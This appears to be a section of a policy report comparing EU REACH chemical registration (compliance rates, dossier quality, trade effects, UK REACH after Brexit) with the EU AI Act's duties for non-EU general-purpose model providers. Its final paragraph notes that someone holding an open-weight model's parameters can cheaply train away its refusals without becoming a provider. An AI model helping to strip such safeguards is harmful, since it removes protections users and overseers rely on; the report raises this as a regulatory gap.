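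Penalties were uncommon too. Authorities in REF-3 gave advice in 69% of non-compliant cases, ordered the company to fix the problem in 23%, imposed fines in 10% and made criminal complaints in 7%. With 155 cases, that is roughly 15 fines and 11 complaints across 28 countries, although some cases were still open when the campaign ended. ECHA reported that most companies complied promptly once advised, and inspectors did not generally seem to regard the breaches as intentional. ECHA nevertheless called for tougher sanctions against persistent offenders. Criminal complaints were more common in REF-7, where authorities made 36 complaints and imposed 17 fines for 180 non-compliant substances.

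None of these penalties fell on a foreign manufacturer for failing to register. A foreign manufacturer would notice the penalties only if its European customer stopped buying or asked for the missing data.

### Why mixtures did worse

The 18% average in REF-12 hides a large difference between substances imported on their own and substances imported in mixtures, such as cleaning products.

| | Imported on their own | Imported in mixtures |
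| --- | --- | --- |
| Registered by the importer | 37% | 38% |
| Registered by an only representative | 56% | 30% |
| Not registered | 7% | 32% |

These percentages imply that mixtures accounted for more than three-quarters of the breaches. ECHA suggests that importers of mixtures may not know the rules or may be unwilling to follow them. Ignorance is plausible, since a company that imports floor cleaner may not think of itself as a chemicals importer.

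But importers registered almost the same share of substances imported on their own as of those imported in mixtures. The only representatives account for the difference, as they covered 56% of the substances imported on their own and 30% of those in mixtures. Where there was no representative, importers generally did not register the substance themselves.

The supply chain probably explains much of this. A company outside the EU that blends a cleaning fluid may buy its ingredients from a dozen manufacturers. If it appoints a representative, it may have to get the information for each registration from those suppliers. Some of them may have representatives too, but a supplier that doesn't know its ingredient ends up in Europe can't tell its representative to cover it. The importer may not have the full recipe. Inspectors also find mixtures harder to trace in customs data, and ECHA has asked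 the European Commission for more detailed tariff codes.

Even in REF-12, where inspectors were looking for breaches, 82% of the substances that needed a registration had one. So the requirement reached most foreign suppliers. It worked best when the manufacturer or its representative dealt directly with the importer, and much less well when another company first blended the substance into a mixture, because the company that had to register was then furthest along the supply chain from the company that knew what was in the product.

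## How good the hazard data were

A company gets its registration number, and with it access to the EU market, once its dossier passes the completeness check. At that point ECHA knows only that every required part of the dossier contains something. It learns whether the data meet the legal requirements only if it later does a compliance check. ECHA did these checks on about 16,100 dossiers between 2009 and 2025, or 23.5% of those submitted, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* (2026).

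### What the two checks can find

Until June 2016, ECHA's completeness check was automatic, and a company could pass it by giving a reason for missing data. EcoMundo's *4 registration dossiers revoked by ECHA* (2017) describes 39 registrations in which companies had said that a study was not ready in time. All 39 passed, although more than 140 toxicity results were missing. When ECHA reopened them in 2016, the companies corrected 35 and ECHA revoked two.

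ECHA's staff now check parts of about 30% of incoming dossiers by hand, mostly to confirm a substance's identity or to see whether a company that leaves out a test gives a reason allowed under REACH. Few dossiers fail. According to ECHA's *Evaluation under REACH* (2018), companies submitted 15,558 new and updated dossiers in 2017. ECHA asked for improvements to 8% of them and eventually rejected 74, or 0.5%. ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives totals for 2025 of 13,978 dossiers, 639 requests for changes and 151 rejections, some for unpaid fees. Few failures are to be expected, since a company can see for itself which parts of its dossier are empty.

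A compliance check is a scientific review in which ECHA compares the studies and arguments in the dossier with the requirements for that tonnage. If ECHA finds a gap, it sends the company a draft decision listing the missing information. The company can comment and EU governments can propose changes before ECHA adopts a final decision with a deadline.

A reviewer reading the study summaries in a dossier can see that a study is missing or that the laboratory used the wrong method, but will have trouble spotting false measurements without someone visiting the laboratory. ECHA requested 12 study audits in 2025, 11 of them chosen at random.

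### Why ECHA's failure rates overstate the problem

ECHA completed 184 new compliance checks in 2016 and issued draft decisions in 168 cases (91%). In 2017 it did so in 151 of 222 cases (68%), and in 2018 it asked for more information in 211 of 286 (74%), according to the Food Packaging Forum (2019), a foundation that follows chemicals policy.

These failure rates are for dossiers that ECHA already suspected were deficient. ECHA uses software to screen its database for likely gaps, and since 2014 it has concentrated on substances that may be seriously harmful and to which people or the environment are significantly exposed. ECHA's *Evaluation under REACH* (2017) warns that the 91% "merely reflects the effectiveness of the screening" and cannot be applied to registrations in general.

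ECHA made 214 checks in 2025 and sent 208 final decisions. These numbers describe different groups of dossiers, because a final decision can come from a check begun in an earlier year. Most of the final decisions in 2016, for example, began as drafts in 2015. The 97% ratio of decisions to checks in 2025 is therefore not a failure rate.

Coverage rose from 4.6% at the end of 2017 to 23.5% because ECHA has become more active and because each check now covers more dossiers. ECHA's 190 full checks in 2025 covered more than 1,170 dossiers on 179 substances, apparently because it examines the joint data for a substance and counts every registration that relies on them.

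The results for the first ten years show how little the checks reveal about the average dossier.

| Tonnes a year | Dossiers | Checked | Checks that led to a draft decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 or more | 18,408 | 1,350 (7.3%) | 934 (69%) |
| 100 to 1,000 | 11,342 | 430 (3.8%) | 332 (77%) |
| 10 to 100 | 5,714 | 71 (1.2%) | 45 (63%) |
| 1 to 10 | 6,929 | 101 (1.5%) | 31 (31%) |
| All | 42,393 | 1,952 (4.6%) | 1,342 (69%) |

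ECHA found faults in 1,342 of the dossiers it checked and none in the other 610. The true failure rate could be anywhere from 3%, if all the unchecked dossiers were sound, to 99%, if they were all faulty. Narrowing that range requires a study that doesn't pick dossiers because they look suspicious.

### The German study

The German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) and the German Environment Agency (UBA) reviewed the hazard data in 1,932 dossiers from the 2010 deadline, all for substances registered at 1,000 tonnes or more a year. They included only dossiers from lead registrants and companies that had registered individually, because the other members of a joint submission file little hazard data of their own.

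The reviewers looked at selected endpoints, which are the individual properties that tests measure. According to the German Environment Agency's *REACH Compliance*, these include repeated-dose toxicity, effects on reproduction and development, genetic damage, and environmental properties such as how quickly a substance breaks down. The reviewers spent five months going through the dossiers by hand with a standard web-based questionnaire, according to a presentation by ECHA (2015).

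*Availability of health and environmental data for high tonnage chemicals under REACH* (Springer, 2015) labels each endpoint "compliant", "non-compliant", "testing proposal" or "complex". "Complex" means that the reviewers had not reached a verdict, usually because the company had offered an argument or other data instead of the standard test.

In this first part of the project, the reviewers could evaluate 1,814 dossiers. They judged 58% non-compliant, in most cases because of one or two endpoints, and found only one dossier that complied on every endpoint. The German Environment Agency's *REACH Compliance* describes two frequent faults: the laboratory had tested a material that did not match the registered substance, or it had not followed the appropriate guideline.

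For the second part, *REACH Compliance* (Springer, Müller and colleagues, 2017) examined the omitted tests and substitutes in the same 1,814 dossiers more closely. The third part covered substances at 100 to 1,000 tonnes. The table's figures for the second part come from *Chemical Evaluation* (Loonen, Romano and colleagues, 2019), a critical report for the European Environmental Bureau, a network of campaign groups. The figures for the third part come from the German Environment Agency's *REACH Compliance* (2020).

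| | First part | Second part | Third part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tonnes a year | 1,000 or more | 1,000 or more | 100 to 1,000 |
| Percentages are shares of | Dossiers | Endpoints | Endpoints (average) |
| Compliant | Under 1% | 31% | 31% |
| Non-compliant | 58% | 32% | 24% |
| Complex (undecided) | About 42% | 37% | 31% |

The third column doesn't add up to 100%, presumably because testing proposals make up most of the rest. Its figures are averages, and the non-compliant share ranged from 9% to 46% depending on the endpoint.

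A single faulty endpoint makes a whole dossier non-compliant, so the percentage of non-compliant dossiers can be much higher than the percentage of non-compliant endpoints. If 100 dossiers each cover eight endpoints and half the dossiers have a single fault, 50% of the dossiers are non-compliant but only about 6% of the endpoints are. Press coverage often confused the two measures. Food Packaging Forum's *Many REACH registrations non-compliant* lists a Euractiv headline, "32% of chemicals non-compliant with EU rules", although the 32% referred to endpoints.

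The non-compliant share is also a minimum, because the complex cases were undecided. In the top tonnage band, the true share was between 32% of endpoints, if every complex case was acceptable, and 69%, if none were.

In the German study, at least 58% of whole dossiers in that band were non-compliant, not far below the 69% ECHA found among dossiers it had picked as suspicious. The comparison is rough because the German reviewers covered fewer endpoints and applied their own criteria, but ECHA's selection may have exaggerated the problem less than one would think. A dossier with one or two faults still contains a lot of usable data, though, and "non-compliant" does not mean the substance is dangerous. The study is also old, and companies have since corrected some of these dossiers.

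Cefic, the European chemical industry's trade association, issued a statement on the study in October 2018. In *Stepping up enforcement of REACH* (2021), it supported giving ECHA the power to revoke the registrations of non-compliant dossiers, a tougher penalty than the law allowed. It wanted clear conditions and a sound legal process, and argued that revocation would put EU and non-EU companies on an equal footing. Companies that have paid for proper studies have a reason to want ECHA to have that power.

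### Why so many dossiers fell short

Many of the faulty dossiers gave a weak argument for not doing a test. According to ECHA's 2018 report, inadequate substitutes for tests and poorly justified omissions caused frequent faults in dossiers for substances above 100 tonnes. Loonen and colleagues consider incorrect omissions the main cause overall.

ECHA has estimated that about 75% of registrations contain read-across, which means using data on one substance to predict the properties of another. This isn't a fault in itself, but the company has to explain why the prediction should hold. ECHA advises companies to show how the similarities and differences between the substances affect the prediction, and to set out the data on both side by side.

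A company has a financial reason to try a weak argument. If ECHA never checks the dossier, the company never pays for the study. If ECHA does check, it generally orders the company to supply the information it already owed. The company may face a national penalty if it ignores that decision, but until then it has mostly gained time. Loonen and colleagues similarly list the low chance of a check, the length of the process and soft enforcement among the incentives not to comply.

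Other dossiers may have been adequate at first and then gone out of date. Companies must update a registration when they learn something new about the risks, or when the uses or tonnage change. ECHA reported in 2017 that most dossiers had never been updated, and Loonen and colleagues put the share at 75%. Some of these may have needed no update. But according to the Food Packaging Forum, ECHA's 2021 review of REACH cited a finding that 55% of companies had no system for keeping dossiers up to date and 18% were breaching the duty to update.

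The data do not seem to have improved much. Companies filed about 45,000 updates between 2021 and 2025, according to the consultancy CIRS Group, or roughly 9,000 a year for a database of around 100,000 registrations. Joint submissions discourage updates, because companies that have already bought access to the data have little incentive to keep contributing. But when ECHA checked 13 dossiers in 2025 from companies that had left joint submissions and filed on their own, almost all were non-compliant.

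Companies did respond when they expected scrutiny. In 2016 ECHA wrote to the registrants of 270 substances to warn them that national authorities were taking an interest in the substances, and the registrants updated 40% of the dossiers within four months. ECHA's figures don't show how many of these updates filled a real gap, but they suggest that at least some companies had better information, or could get it quickly, and had not filed it.

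### What happened after ECHA asked for data

Most companies eventually supplied acceptable data. ECHA reviews the dossier again after the deadline, and it found that 92% of the endpoints it followed up in 2016 now complied, compared with 85% in 2017. Both figures include tests that companies had proposed themselves, so the rate for compliance checks alone may have been lower.

A more recent figure is lower, but companies may not have become less cooperative, because the earlier percentages counted endpoints and this one counts cases. In 2024 ECHA finished its follow-up on 241 substances, and companies had provided the requested information in about 70% of cases, according to National Law Review's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* (2025). ECHA referred the other 30% to national authorities. A decision now typically contains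 about five requests. If companies met each request 93% of the time, independently of the others, they would meet all five in only about 70% of cases.

In 2018 ECHA said companies took an average of two to three years to update a dossier after a decision, partly because it was asking for longer studies. Updates can take longer if the company resists. In a case before the EU's General Court, recorded on lagen.nu, ECHA ordered a company in December 2017 to supply several studies, including a 90-day toxicity study by January 2019. The dossier still did not comply in June 2020, when ECHA told the company that it had informed the Italian authorities, who could consider enforcement.

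A substance normally stays on the market throughout. An AI developer will often have replaced its model by the time such a process ends.

National authorities get results in many of the cases that ECHA refers to them. From 2012 to 2017, ECHA issued 207 statements that a company had not complied with a decision, and 69 cases were still open at the end of 2017.

Even a compliant dossier may not contain enough information to judge whether a substance is safe. EU governments evaluate some suspect substances in depth, and they can ask for information beyond the standard requirements. Of the 221 substances they evaluated between 2012 and 2017, they needed more information on 159 (72%). These substances had already raised concerns, so the share would probably be lower for chemicals in general. Still, REACH was much better at getting companies to produce evidence than at making sure the evidence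 was sufficient.

### Whether ECHA can revoke a registration

ECHA revokes registrations fairly often. In 2025 it issued 206 decisions revoking or invalidating them, in some cases because the company no longer existed. After Brexit, it announced that it would revoke 2,900 registrations that British companies had not transferred to anyone in the EU, according to EcoMundo's *Brexit*. It can also revoke a registration if it reopens a dossier and the company fails to complete it, as it did twice after the 2016 campaign.

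But ECHA has no legal mandate to revoke market access on the basis of a compliance check, as it explained in a statement reproduced by Chemycal, a regulatory news service. It has to leave enforcement to national authorities. "No data, no market" is therefore a fair description only of cases where a company loses its registration because no one in the EU is answerable for it or because part of the dossier is empty. A company cannot lose its registration because ECHA has judged the data inadequate.

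A planned revision of REACH would have changed this. According to H2Compliance's *EU REACH Revision*, the most prominent proposal on dossier quality was a procedure for revoking the registration numbers of companies that persistently failed to comply with evaluation decisions.

The European Commission announced the REACH revision in 2020 and postponed it several times. In September 2025 the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal reviewer of draft laws, rejected a first version. On 27 April 2026 Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not issue its proposal (National Law Review, *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH*, 2026). She cited the need for legal certainty.

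According to the Council of the European Union's background paper *REACH Regulation* (2026), the Commission now intends to adapt REACH through technical measures agreed with national governments and to strengthen enforcement against non-compliant imports. The technical measures can change the data requirements, but a new power to revoke registrations would probably need the legislation that the Commission has set aside.

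ECHA's latest five-year review, published in June 2026, covers 2021 to 2025. In that period ECHA examined more than 10,000 dossiers and issued 1,198 decisions requesting 6,693 pieces of information, according to CIRS Group. Its checks now cover 34.5% of substances above 100 tonnes. *Five years on* (Transition Pathways Platform, 2026), published on an EU industry website, reports that the review shows better dossiers, but many substances still await full evaluation. CIRS Group's summary also mentions substantial non-compliance and a backlog in following up decisions. In a notice reproduced by Certifico (2026), ECHA lists data quality and the lack of timely updates among the main challenges.

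### Whether foreign companies filed worse data

Neither ECHA's published statistics nor the German results separate EU registrants from non-EU ones, so it is impossible to tell whether foreign manufacturers supplied better or worse data than European ones, or whether they responded differently to ECHA's decisions. Inspectors found that importers were more likely than EU manufacturers to have no registration, but that doesn't show how good the data were when a foreign supplier did register.

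The question has become more important because importers and only representatives now account for 81% of registrations, according to CIRS Group. Outsiders would struggle to answer it. ClientEarth, an environmental law organisation, complains in *No data no market* (2023) that ECHA withholds the names of the companies behind only representatives and of companies that break their registration obligations.

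Even with the names, it would be hard to assign blame, because companies in a joint submission share their data. If the 90-day study is inadequate, every company in the group has the same gap, whether a German company or one in Gujarat commissioned it. A fair comparison would have to consider who led each submission and who supplied each study.

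## What REACH did to trade and to chemical law in other countries

A manufacturer abroad that finds registration too expensive can stop selling to Europe, and European inspectors will never hear about it. Trade statistics might show it. If REACH drove out many foreign suppliers, EU imports of chemicals should have fallen or grown more slowly than they would have without it.

### Why the effect on imports is hard to measure

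There are few good estimates of how registration affected trade. REACH came into force about a year before the 2008 financial crisis cut world trade, and the first big registration deadline fell in 2010, during the recovery. Customs statistics are also coarse, since one tariff code can cover many substances. Each company's deadline depended largely on its own tonnage, which public trade data don't show, so economists can't easily use the staggered deadlines to compare chemicals that already needed registration with chemicals that didn't yet.

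The closest econometric work concerns other European rules on chemicals. Canzian, Giua and Verzillo (2020), in *Impact of interventions regulating Endocrine Disruptors on trade dynamics*, used United Nations data on imports between countries from 1995 to 2018. They started from a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them and factors such as a common language. To this they added a comparison of affected and unaffected trade, before and after a rule. In simplified form:

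ln(trade) = β₁ × Post + β₂ × Treated + β₃ × (Post × Treated) + controls

"Post" is 1 in the years when the rule applies and 0 before. "Treated" is 1 for trade the rule affects and 0 for other trade. β₃ is the change in affected trade minus the change in unaffected trade over the same years. If the two kinds of trade would otherwise have moved together, a β₃ of −0.1 would mean that the rule reduced affected trade by about 10%.

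Canzian and colleagues studied restrictions introduced in 1999 on certain phthalates, which soften plastics, and a 2016 ban on a sunscreen ingredient in cosmetics. Within the EU, they compared plasticisers with polyethylene, which the restrictions didn't affect. They also compared trade involving EU countries with trade among other countries. Trade in plasticisers fell after 1999, while trade in skin-care products rose after the ban.

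Both results are hard to interpret. The EU introduced the phthalate restrictions at several times, so the paper doesn't claim that they caused the fall. The rise in cosmetics could mean that European manufacturers adapted to the higher standard and sold more, or that European shoppers came to prefer products made in the EU. The customs categories also include many products that never contained the substances. Both rules limited what a product could contain, so the results are weak evidence about a duty to supply data. They do show that trade doesn't always fall when a rule gets stricter.

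### What companies reported

Most of the evidence on REACH itself comes from surveys of companies. The European Commission's *Monitoring the Impacts of REACH on Innovation, Competitiveness and SMEs* (2015) draws on 1,076 telephone interviews with firms in 15 EU countries and 566 online responses. Between 80% and 85% of respondents reported no change in imports or exports, and the rest showed no clear trend. But this figure seems mainly to concern trade between European countries. Two-thirds of respondents saw no effect on competition with the rest of the world. Among the firms that did see an effect, manufacturers and importers mostly reported harm, partly because dealing with suppliers outside the EU had become more expensive.

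These surveys probably include almost no suppliers that stopped selling to Europe. A European buyer that lost a supplier in Gujarat and found another in Shandong might well report no effect.

About 30% of the firms that responded online had seen a substance withdrawn from the market. The share of substances withdrawn could be quite different, because one withdrawal can affect many customers. Affected firms usually switched suppliers or changed the recipe. Companies tended to drop products that sold in small amounts for little money, products near the end of their commercial life, and products with worrying hazards. Losing some of the hazardous products was presumably a benefit of the law, but the Commission's study did not assess effects on health or the environment, so its findings can't be used to estimate how many of the withdrawals were beneficial.

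Most firms paid the registration costs out of their own margins. A later British document, Defra's *UK REACH Alternative Transitional Registration Model (ATRm)* (2024), cites figures from the same study: 69–78% of firms absorbed the costs, 19–22% raised prices and 13% altered production. (Defra is the UK's environment ministry.)

Small firms had a harder time, mainly because the cost of a dossier doesn't shrink with sales. The Commission's study estimated the total cost of the 2013 deadline at €459 million for 2,998 substances, or about €153,000 each. That is €153 a tonne when spread over 1,000 tonnes, but €1,530 a tonne over 100. Smaller firms also complained about the price of letters of access, and a case study found some of the cost-sharing rules used in 2010 unfair and discriminatory.

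REACH may have helped some foreign suppliers. European companies had invested in making their non-EU supply chains compliant, and the study found that this made it harder to change suppliers in the short term. Foreign manufacturers already in a compliant supply chain therefore had some protection from rivals that weren't.

There is less evidence on poorer countries. *Implications of REACH for Developing Countries* (Ackerman, Stanton and colleagues, 2007) considered how REACH might affect them, but REACH was then only months old and nobody could yet measure its effects.

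### The complaints at the World Trade Organization

Foreign governments objected to REACH before it became law. From 2003 they raised it in the World Trade Organization's Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade, where members question each other's product rules. Around 30 members eventually raised concerns, including the United States, Japan, China, India and Brazil. In June 2009 the committee debated 48 trade concerns, three of them about EU chemicals policy, according to the research institute IISD. Japan questioned EU controls on organotin compounds and on dimethyl fumarate, a chemical that prevents mould. The United States questioned requirements for "REACH accreditation", which presumably meant registration.

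One complaint was that a German manufacturer could register its own product, while an American one had to rely on its customers to do so or pay an "only representative". The EU treated them differently because it has no authority over a company in Ohio.

Another complaint concerned plastics. Polymers are exempt from registration, but whoever makes or imports one must generally register the monomers, the small molecules it is built from, unless someone further up the supply chain already has. A European plastics maker usually buys monomers that its supplier has registered. An importer of finished polymer often has no such supplier, so it has to find out which monomers a foreign factory used. Several companies challenged this rule, but the EU's Court of Justice upheld it in 2009. Governments also complained about the cost to small exporters and the complexity of the guidance.

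The WTO never ruled on REACH, and the only-representative rule has survived two decades of complaints. The WTO's committee can only discuss a measure, and a dispute panel hears a case only if a member files a formal complaint, which none did. WTO rules forbid countries from treating imports less favourably than their own products or restricting trade more than necessary for a legitimate aim such as protecting health. REACH required the same hazard data from European producers, so a complainant would have had to show that REACH worked against imports in practice, or that a milder measure would protect health equally well. Governments settle most product disputes by talking, and exporters that had already paid for registration had less reason to want the requirement gone.

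### Similar laws elsewhere

While some governments were complaining about REACH, the European Commission's 2015 study noted that others outside the EU were already putting similar approaches in place. South Korea's version, known as K-REACH, took effect that year. It requires companies to register substances, with more data for larger tonnages, and lets a foreign manufacturer appoint a representative in Korea. Türkiye followed the European text more closely in a 2017 regulation called KKDİK. Türkiye originally required registration by the end of 2023, then moved the deadlines to 2026, 2028 and 2030, depending mainly on tonnage.

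The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this kind of influence the "Brussels effect". She argued in a 2012 article and a 2020 book that the EU can set rules for the world without negotiating with anyone. First, global companies adopt the EU's standard everywhere because that is easier than running two systems. Once they have paid to comply, they may lobby their own governments to impose the same standard on domestic rivals.

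Bradford thinks this happens only under certain conditions. The market must be large, and its government must have both the expertise to regulate it and the will to set strict rules. Companies must be unable to escape the rules by moving, as when a rule depends on where the customers are rather than where the factory is. Companies must also find it hard to produce or behave differently in different markets.

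Chemicals meet all of these conditions except the last, which they meet only in part. A company can register a solvent for Europe and sell the same solvent, or a more hazardous one, in a country that requires no registration, so it doesn't have to make a safer product for everyone. But a toxicity study done for Europe is just as valid in Brazil, and using it there costs little if the owner agrees. The data should therefore spread further than the safer products. The same may be true of test results for an AI model that the developer sells in the same form worldwide.

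The spread of similar laws gives some support to Bradford's account, but it also had other causes. Türkiye is a candidate for EU membership and has a customs union with the EU, so it had reasons to copy EU law that have little to do with companies' lobbying. South Korea passed its law in 2013, soon after investigators linked a disinfectant for household humidifiers to many deaths. The EU also made an effort to spread its rules by consulting foreign companies and governments during the drafting and answering trading partners' concerns at the WTO, whereas Bradford attributes the spread of EU rules mostly to the market.

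The United States is the main counterexample. American chemical companies sell a great deal in Europe and had to produce data for REACH. Yet when Congress rewrote the country's chemicals law in 2016, it did not adopt a general duty to register existing substances with hazard data. The new law made it easier for the Environmental Protection Agency to order tests, but the agency still has to choose which existing chemicals to examine. A large exporting country can evidently accept Europe's rule for its exports without adopting it at home.

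### The same demand from a smaller market

Brexit was close to an experiment on the effect of market size. At the end of 2020 Great Britain left EU REACH and adopted UK REACH, a near-copy that applied to most of the same substances and many of the same companies. Northern Ireland stayed under the EU law. Great Britain has roughly a seventh of the EU's population.

About 20,000 substances on the British market already had EU registrations, but the new regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), did not receive the data behind them, according to Defra's *Summary of responses and government response* (2026). British companies would have had to buy the right to use the data from the groups of EU companies that owned the studies. Defra estimated the cost, mostly for evidence that already existed, at about £2 billion by 2030 (range £1.3 billion to £3.3 billion). That is roughly £100,000 per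 substance.

The estimate is shaky. The *RPC Opinion*, the Regulatory Policy Committee's official review of the government's case for one of the postponements, called the supporting evidence limited. But companies clearly resented paying twice. In Manufacturing Chemist's *UK REACH ATRm*, Tim Doggett, head of the trade association CBA, says industry had paid more than half a billion pounds to access EU REACH before Brexit.

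Anyone could read much of the information on ECHA's website, but companies told Defra that they might still face legal action if they copied safe exposure levels from the site into a British registration without paying the study's owner. The rights companies had acquired to use each other's studies for EU registrations did not automatically extend to Britain.

To keep chemicals on sale in the meantime, the government let British holders of EU registrations carry them over for free. According to HSE's *Recognising your EU REACH registrations under UK REACH (grandfathering)*, holders first provide the old registration number, the identity of the company and the substance, and details of manufacture and use, and can submit the full data later.

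Companies based in the EU could not carry over their registrations, and the lawyers Tilling and Gillett point out in *UK REACH* that this focus on the UK left out many EU businesses. After Brexit, their British customers went from being downstream users to being importers, and had to register unless the supplier appointed a representative in Britain. Those customers could get more time to register by notifying HSE.

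The government then kept moving the dates for full registration. Defra's *Summary of responses and government response* (2025) gives the history up to the latest change. That change took effect on 6 August 2026, according to CIRS Group's *UK REACH transitional registration deadline extension regulation officially published*.

| Year of decision | Deadlines for full registration |
| --- | --- |
| 2019 | October 2021 |
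| 2020 | October 2023, 2025 and 2027 |
| 2023 | October 2026, 2028 and 2030 |
| 2026 | October 2029, 2030 and 2031 |

The first deadline is now eight years later than the original one. In the 2025 consultation, 205 of 210 respondents ranked the existing timetable last. Most wanted a final deadline as late as 2033. Environmental groups preferred a slightly earlier start and a finish in April 2031, because every delay leaves the regulator without safety data for longer. The government also postponed the dates by which HSE must check at least 20% of dossiers, because the dossiers would otherwise contain little to check.

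### What Britain decided to ask for instead

In March 2026 the government decided it didn't need most of the data. Companies re-registering an existing substance will submit "hazard conclusions", such as how the substance is classified, without the full set of studies behind them. HSE will be able to demand the underlying data later if it has a reason to. It will also start from EU decisions and depart from them only for compelling reasons. A consultation on the legal text ran until 10 November 2026 (Jackson, 2026, *Defra Launches Technical Consultation on ATRm*).

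Under Defra's 2024 proposal, companies would have supplied less hazard data but more detail on how people in Great Britain use each chemical and are exposed to it. Defra had found that this information in EU registrations was often incomplete or too vague for a regulator to use. Of those who responded, 42% disagreed that the extra detail would help, many citing the cost, and 20% agreed. The government dropped the extra requirement and kept the reduction in hazard data. Businesses and industry associations sent 184 of the 241 responses, and charities and other non-governmental organisations sent 12.

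The government estimates that the reform will cut compliance costs by about 70%, to around £600 million, according to Intertek (2026), a testing company. Manufacturing Chemist's *UK REACH reform falls short as industry warns of £500m+ compliance bill* quotes an industry body that expects duplicated work to cost more than £500 million even after the reform. The government and the industry body disagree about whether this is acceptable, but their figures are close.

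Britain will get two of the four results: someone answerable for each substance and a summary of existing evidence. It will get little new evidence, and HSE will usually have to ask for the studies to check a conclusion.

Market size is part of the explanation. A company pays much the same for access to a study whether it plans to sell to 67 million people or 450 million, so it is more likely to abandon a smaller market. Defra warned that companies might decide not to register and that some substances could disappear from the British market. But the government backed down before companies had to choose, so nobody knows how many would have left. Britain also had less to gain than the EU did in 2007, because the EU had already obtained the evidence and published much of it. The government of a small market might have been less willing to back down if it had been the first to require the data.

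Britain does demand the full data for "novel" substances, which had no EU registration before 2021. HSE received 116 registrations for these between 2021 and 2025, 83 of them in the lowest tonnage band, where the required tests are cheapest. So some suppliers will produce a full dossier for a market of this size, although there is no count of those that decided not to.

By the end of 2025 HSE had checked 51 of the 116 dossiers, only 13 of them that year, and asked for more data in 11 cases, according to its *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)*. In the lowest band it found gaps in 8 of 40 dossiers (20%), compared with 31% in ECHA's first decade of checks. These numbers are small, and both regulators chose which dossiers to examine, so British dossiers may not be any better. HSE has hardly begun on the roughly 20,000 older substances, because most of their dossiers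 still contain little data.

HSE has also started to reuse European tests. In one case, a company sent the same testing proposal to HSE and ECHA. HSE asked for a study of gene mutations in cultured cells, while ECHA asked for a test of DNA damage in live animals. The company ran ECHA's test and sent the result to both regulators, and HSE accepted it.

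## What the EU AI Act demands from developers outside the EU

REACH places no duties on foreign manufacturers and influences them through their European customers. The AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), puts duties on foreign companies directly. Article 2 covers every company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A foreign developer that sells a model in the EU without the required safety records is therefore breaking EU law.

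*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the main rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 or August 2028. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the duties for general-purpose models hardly changed.

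### How a model reaches the EU market

A company is the "provider" of a model if it develops the model, or pays someone else to, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Placing on the market means making the model available there for the first time in the course of business, for money or free of charge. The model doesn't have to pass through customs, so the definition also covers one that runs only on servers in the United States.

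The European Commission explained how it interprets these terms in guidelines published in July 2025. They are not binding but will guide enforcement, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single calculations on numbers) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

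A developer places such a model on the market when it first offers Europeans access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. It can also do so by building the model into a chatbot or phone app, or by uploading the model's parameters for anyone to download. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, describes API access as one of the main ways developers do this.

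The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. But the guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its large pre-training run, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, and they require documentation for its whole life. So once a model is on sale, its provider needs records going back to that run. How far the Act covers a model that a developer uses only in-house is disputed.

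### The representative, and why models have no importer

A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, in writing, before it places a model on the market (Article 54). EU laws on data protection, online platforms, cybersecurity and medical devices contain similar requirements (Friedl, 2025).

The representative must check that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation and met its other obligations. It must keep a copy of the documentation for ten years and give the AI Office whatever is necessary to show compliance if the Office makes a reasoned request. If it has reason to believe that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why.

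A chemical manufacturer can choose whether to appoint an only representative, but an AI provider without a base in the EU must appoint a representative unless it offers only open-source models without systemic risk. The AI representative also carries less responsibility, because the AI Act leaves the duties and the fines in Article 101 with the provider. The Act sets specific fines for the representatives of high-risk systems but not for those of general-purpose models. A small consultancy in Dublin could take the job at little risk, but it would struggle to judge whether a laboratory in California had tested its model properly.

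A company doesn't need a representative if its EU subsidiary is the provider, as Anthropic Ireland is for Anthropic's models. The AI Office then deals with the subsidiary, which is on EU territory but still depends on its American parent for the evidence.

Article 23 gives importers duties only for high-risk AI systems. Once those rules apply, an importer will have to verify that the foreign provider has assessed the system, written the documentation, attached the CE mark that shows conformity with EU rules, and appointed a representative. If the importer has sufficient reason to think the system doesn't comply, it must not sell it. General-purpose models have no importer in law, because the Act's definition of "importer" covers only AI systems.

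The Act doesn't explain the difference. It probably comes from EU law on physical products, which the high-risk rules follow closely. A foreign medical device often reaches Europe through a separate trading company, which can check the paperwork. A frontier developer usually sells directly to users over the internet. Selling directly makes it easier to know who is responsible, but it removes the customer pressure that led many chemical manufacturers to appoint representatives. A European business that buys access to a model doesn't have to check first whether the developer has complied.

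### When someone else becomes the provider

Companies often modify another company's model, for example by training it further on legal documents. Under the guidelines quoted by PYMNTS, not every modification makes the modifier a provider. According to CMS, a company becomes a provider only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and its duties as a provider then cover only the modification.

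Under the guidelines, anyone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If they can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other.

Hardly anyone who modifies a frontier model will use close to that much computing power. That is sensible for the law firm with its legal documents, but computing power is a poor measure of how much safety a modification removes. Someone who has an open-weight model's parameters can often train away its refusals for a tiny fraction of the original training cost. Under the guidelines' test, that person would not become a provider, and the original developer's test results would describe a model that behaves quite differently from the modified one.

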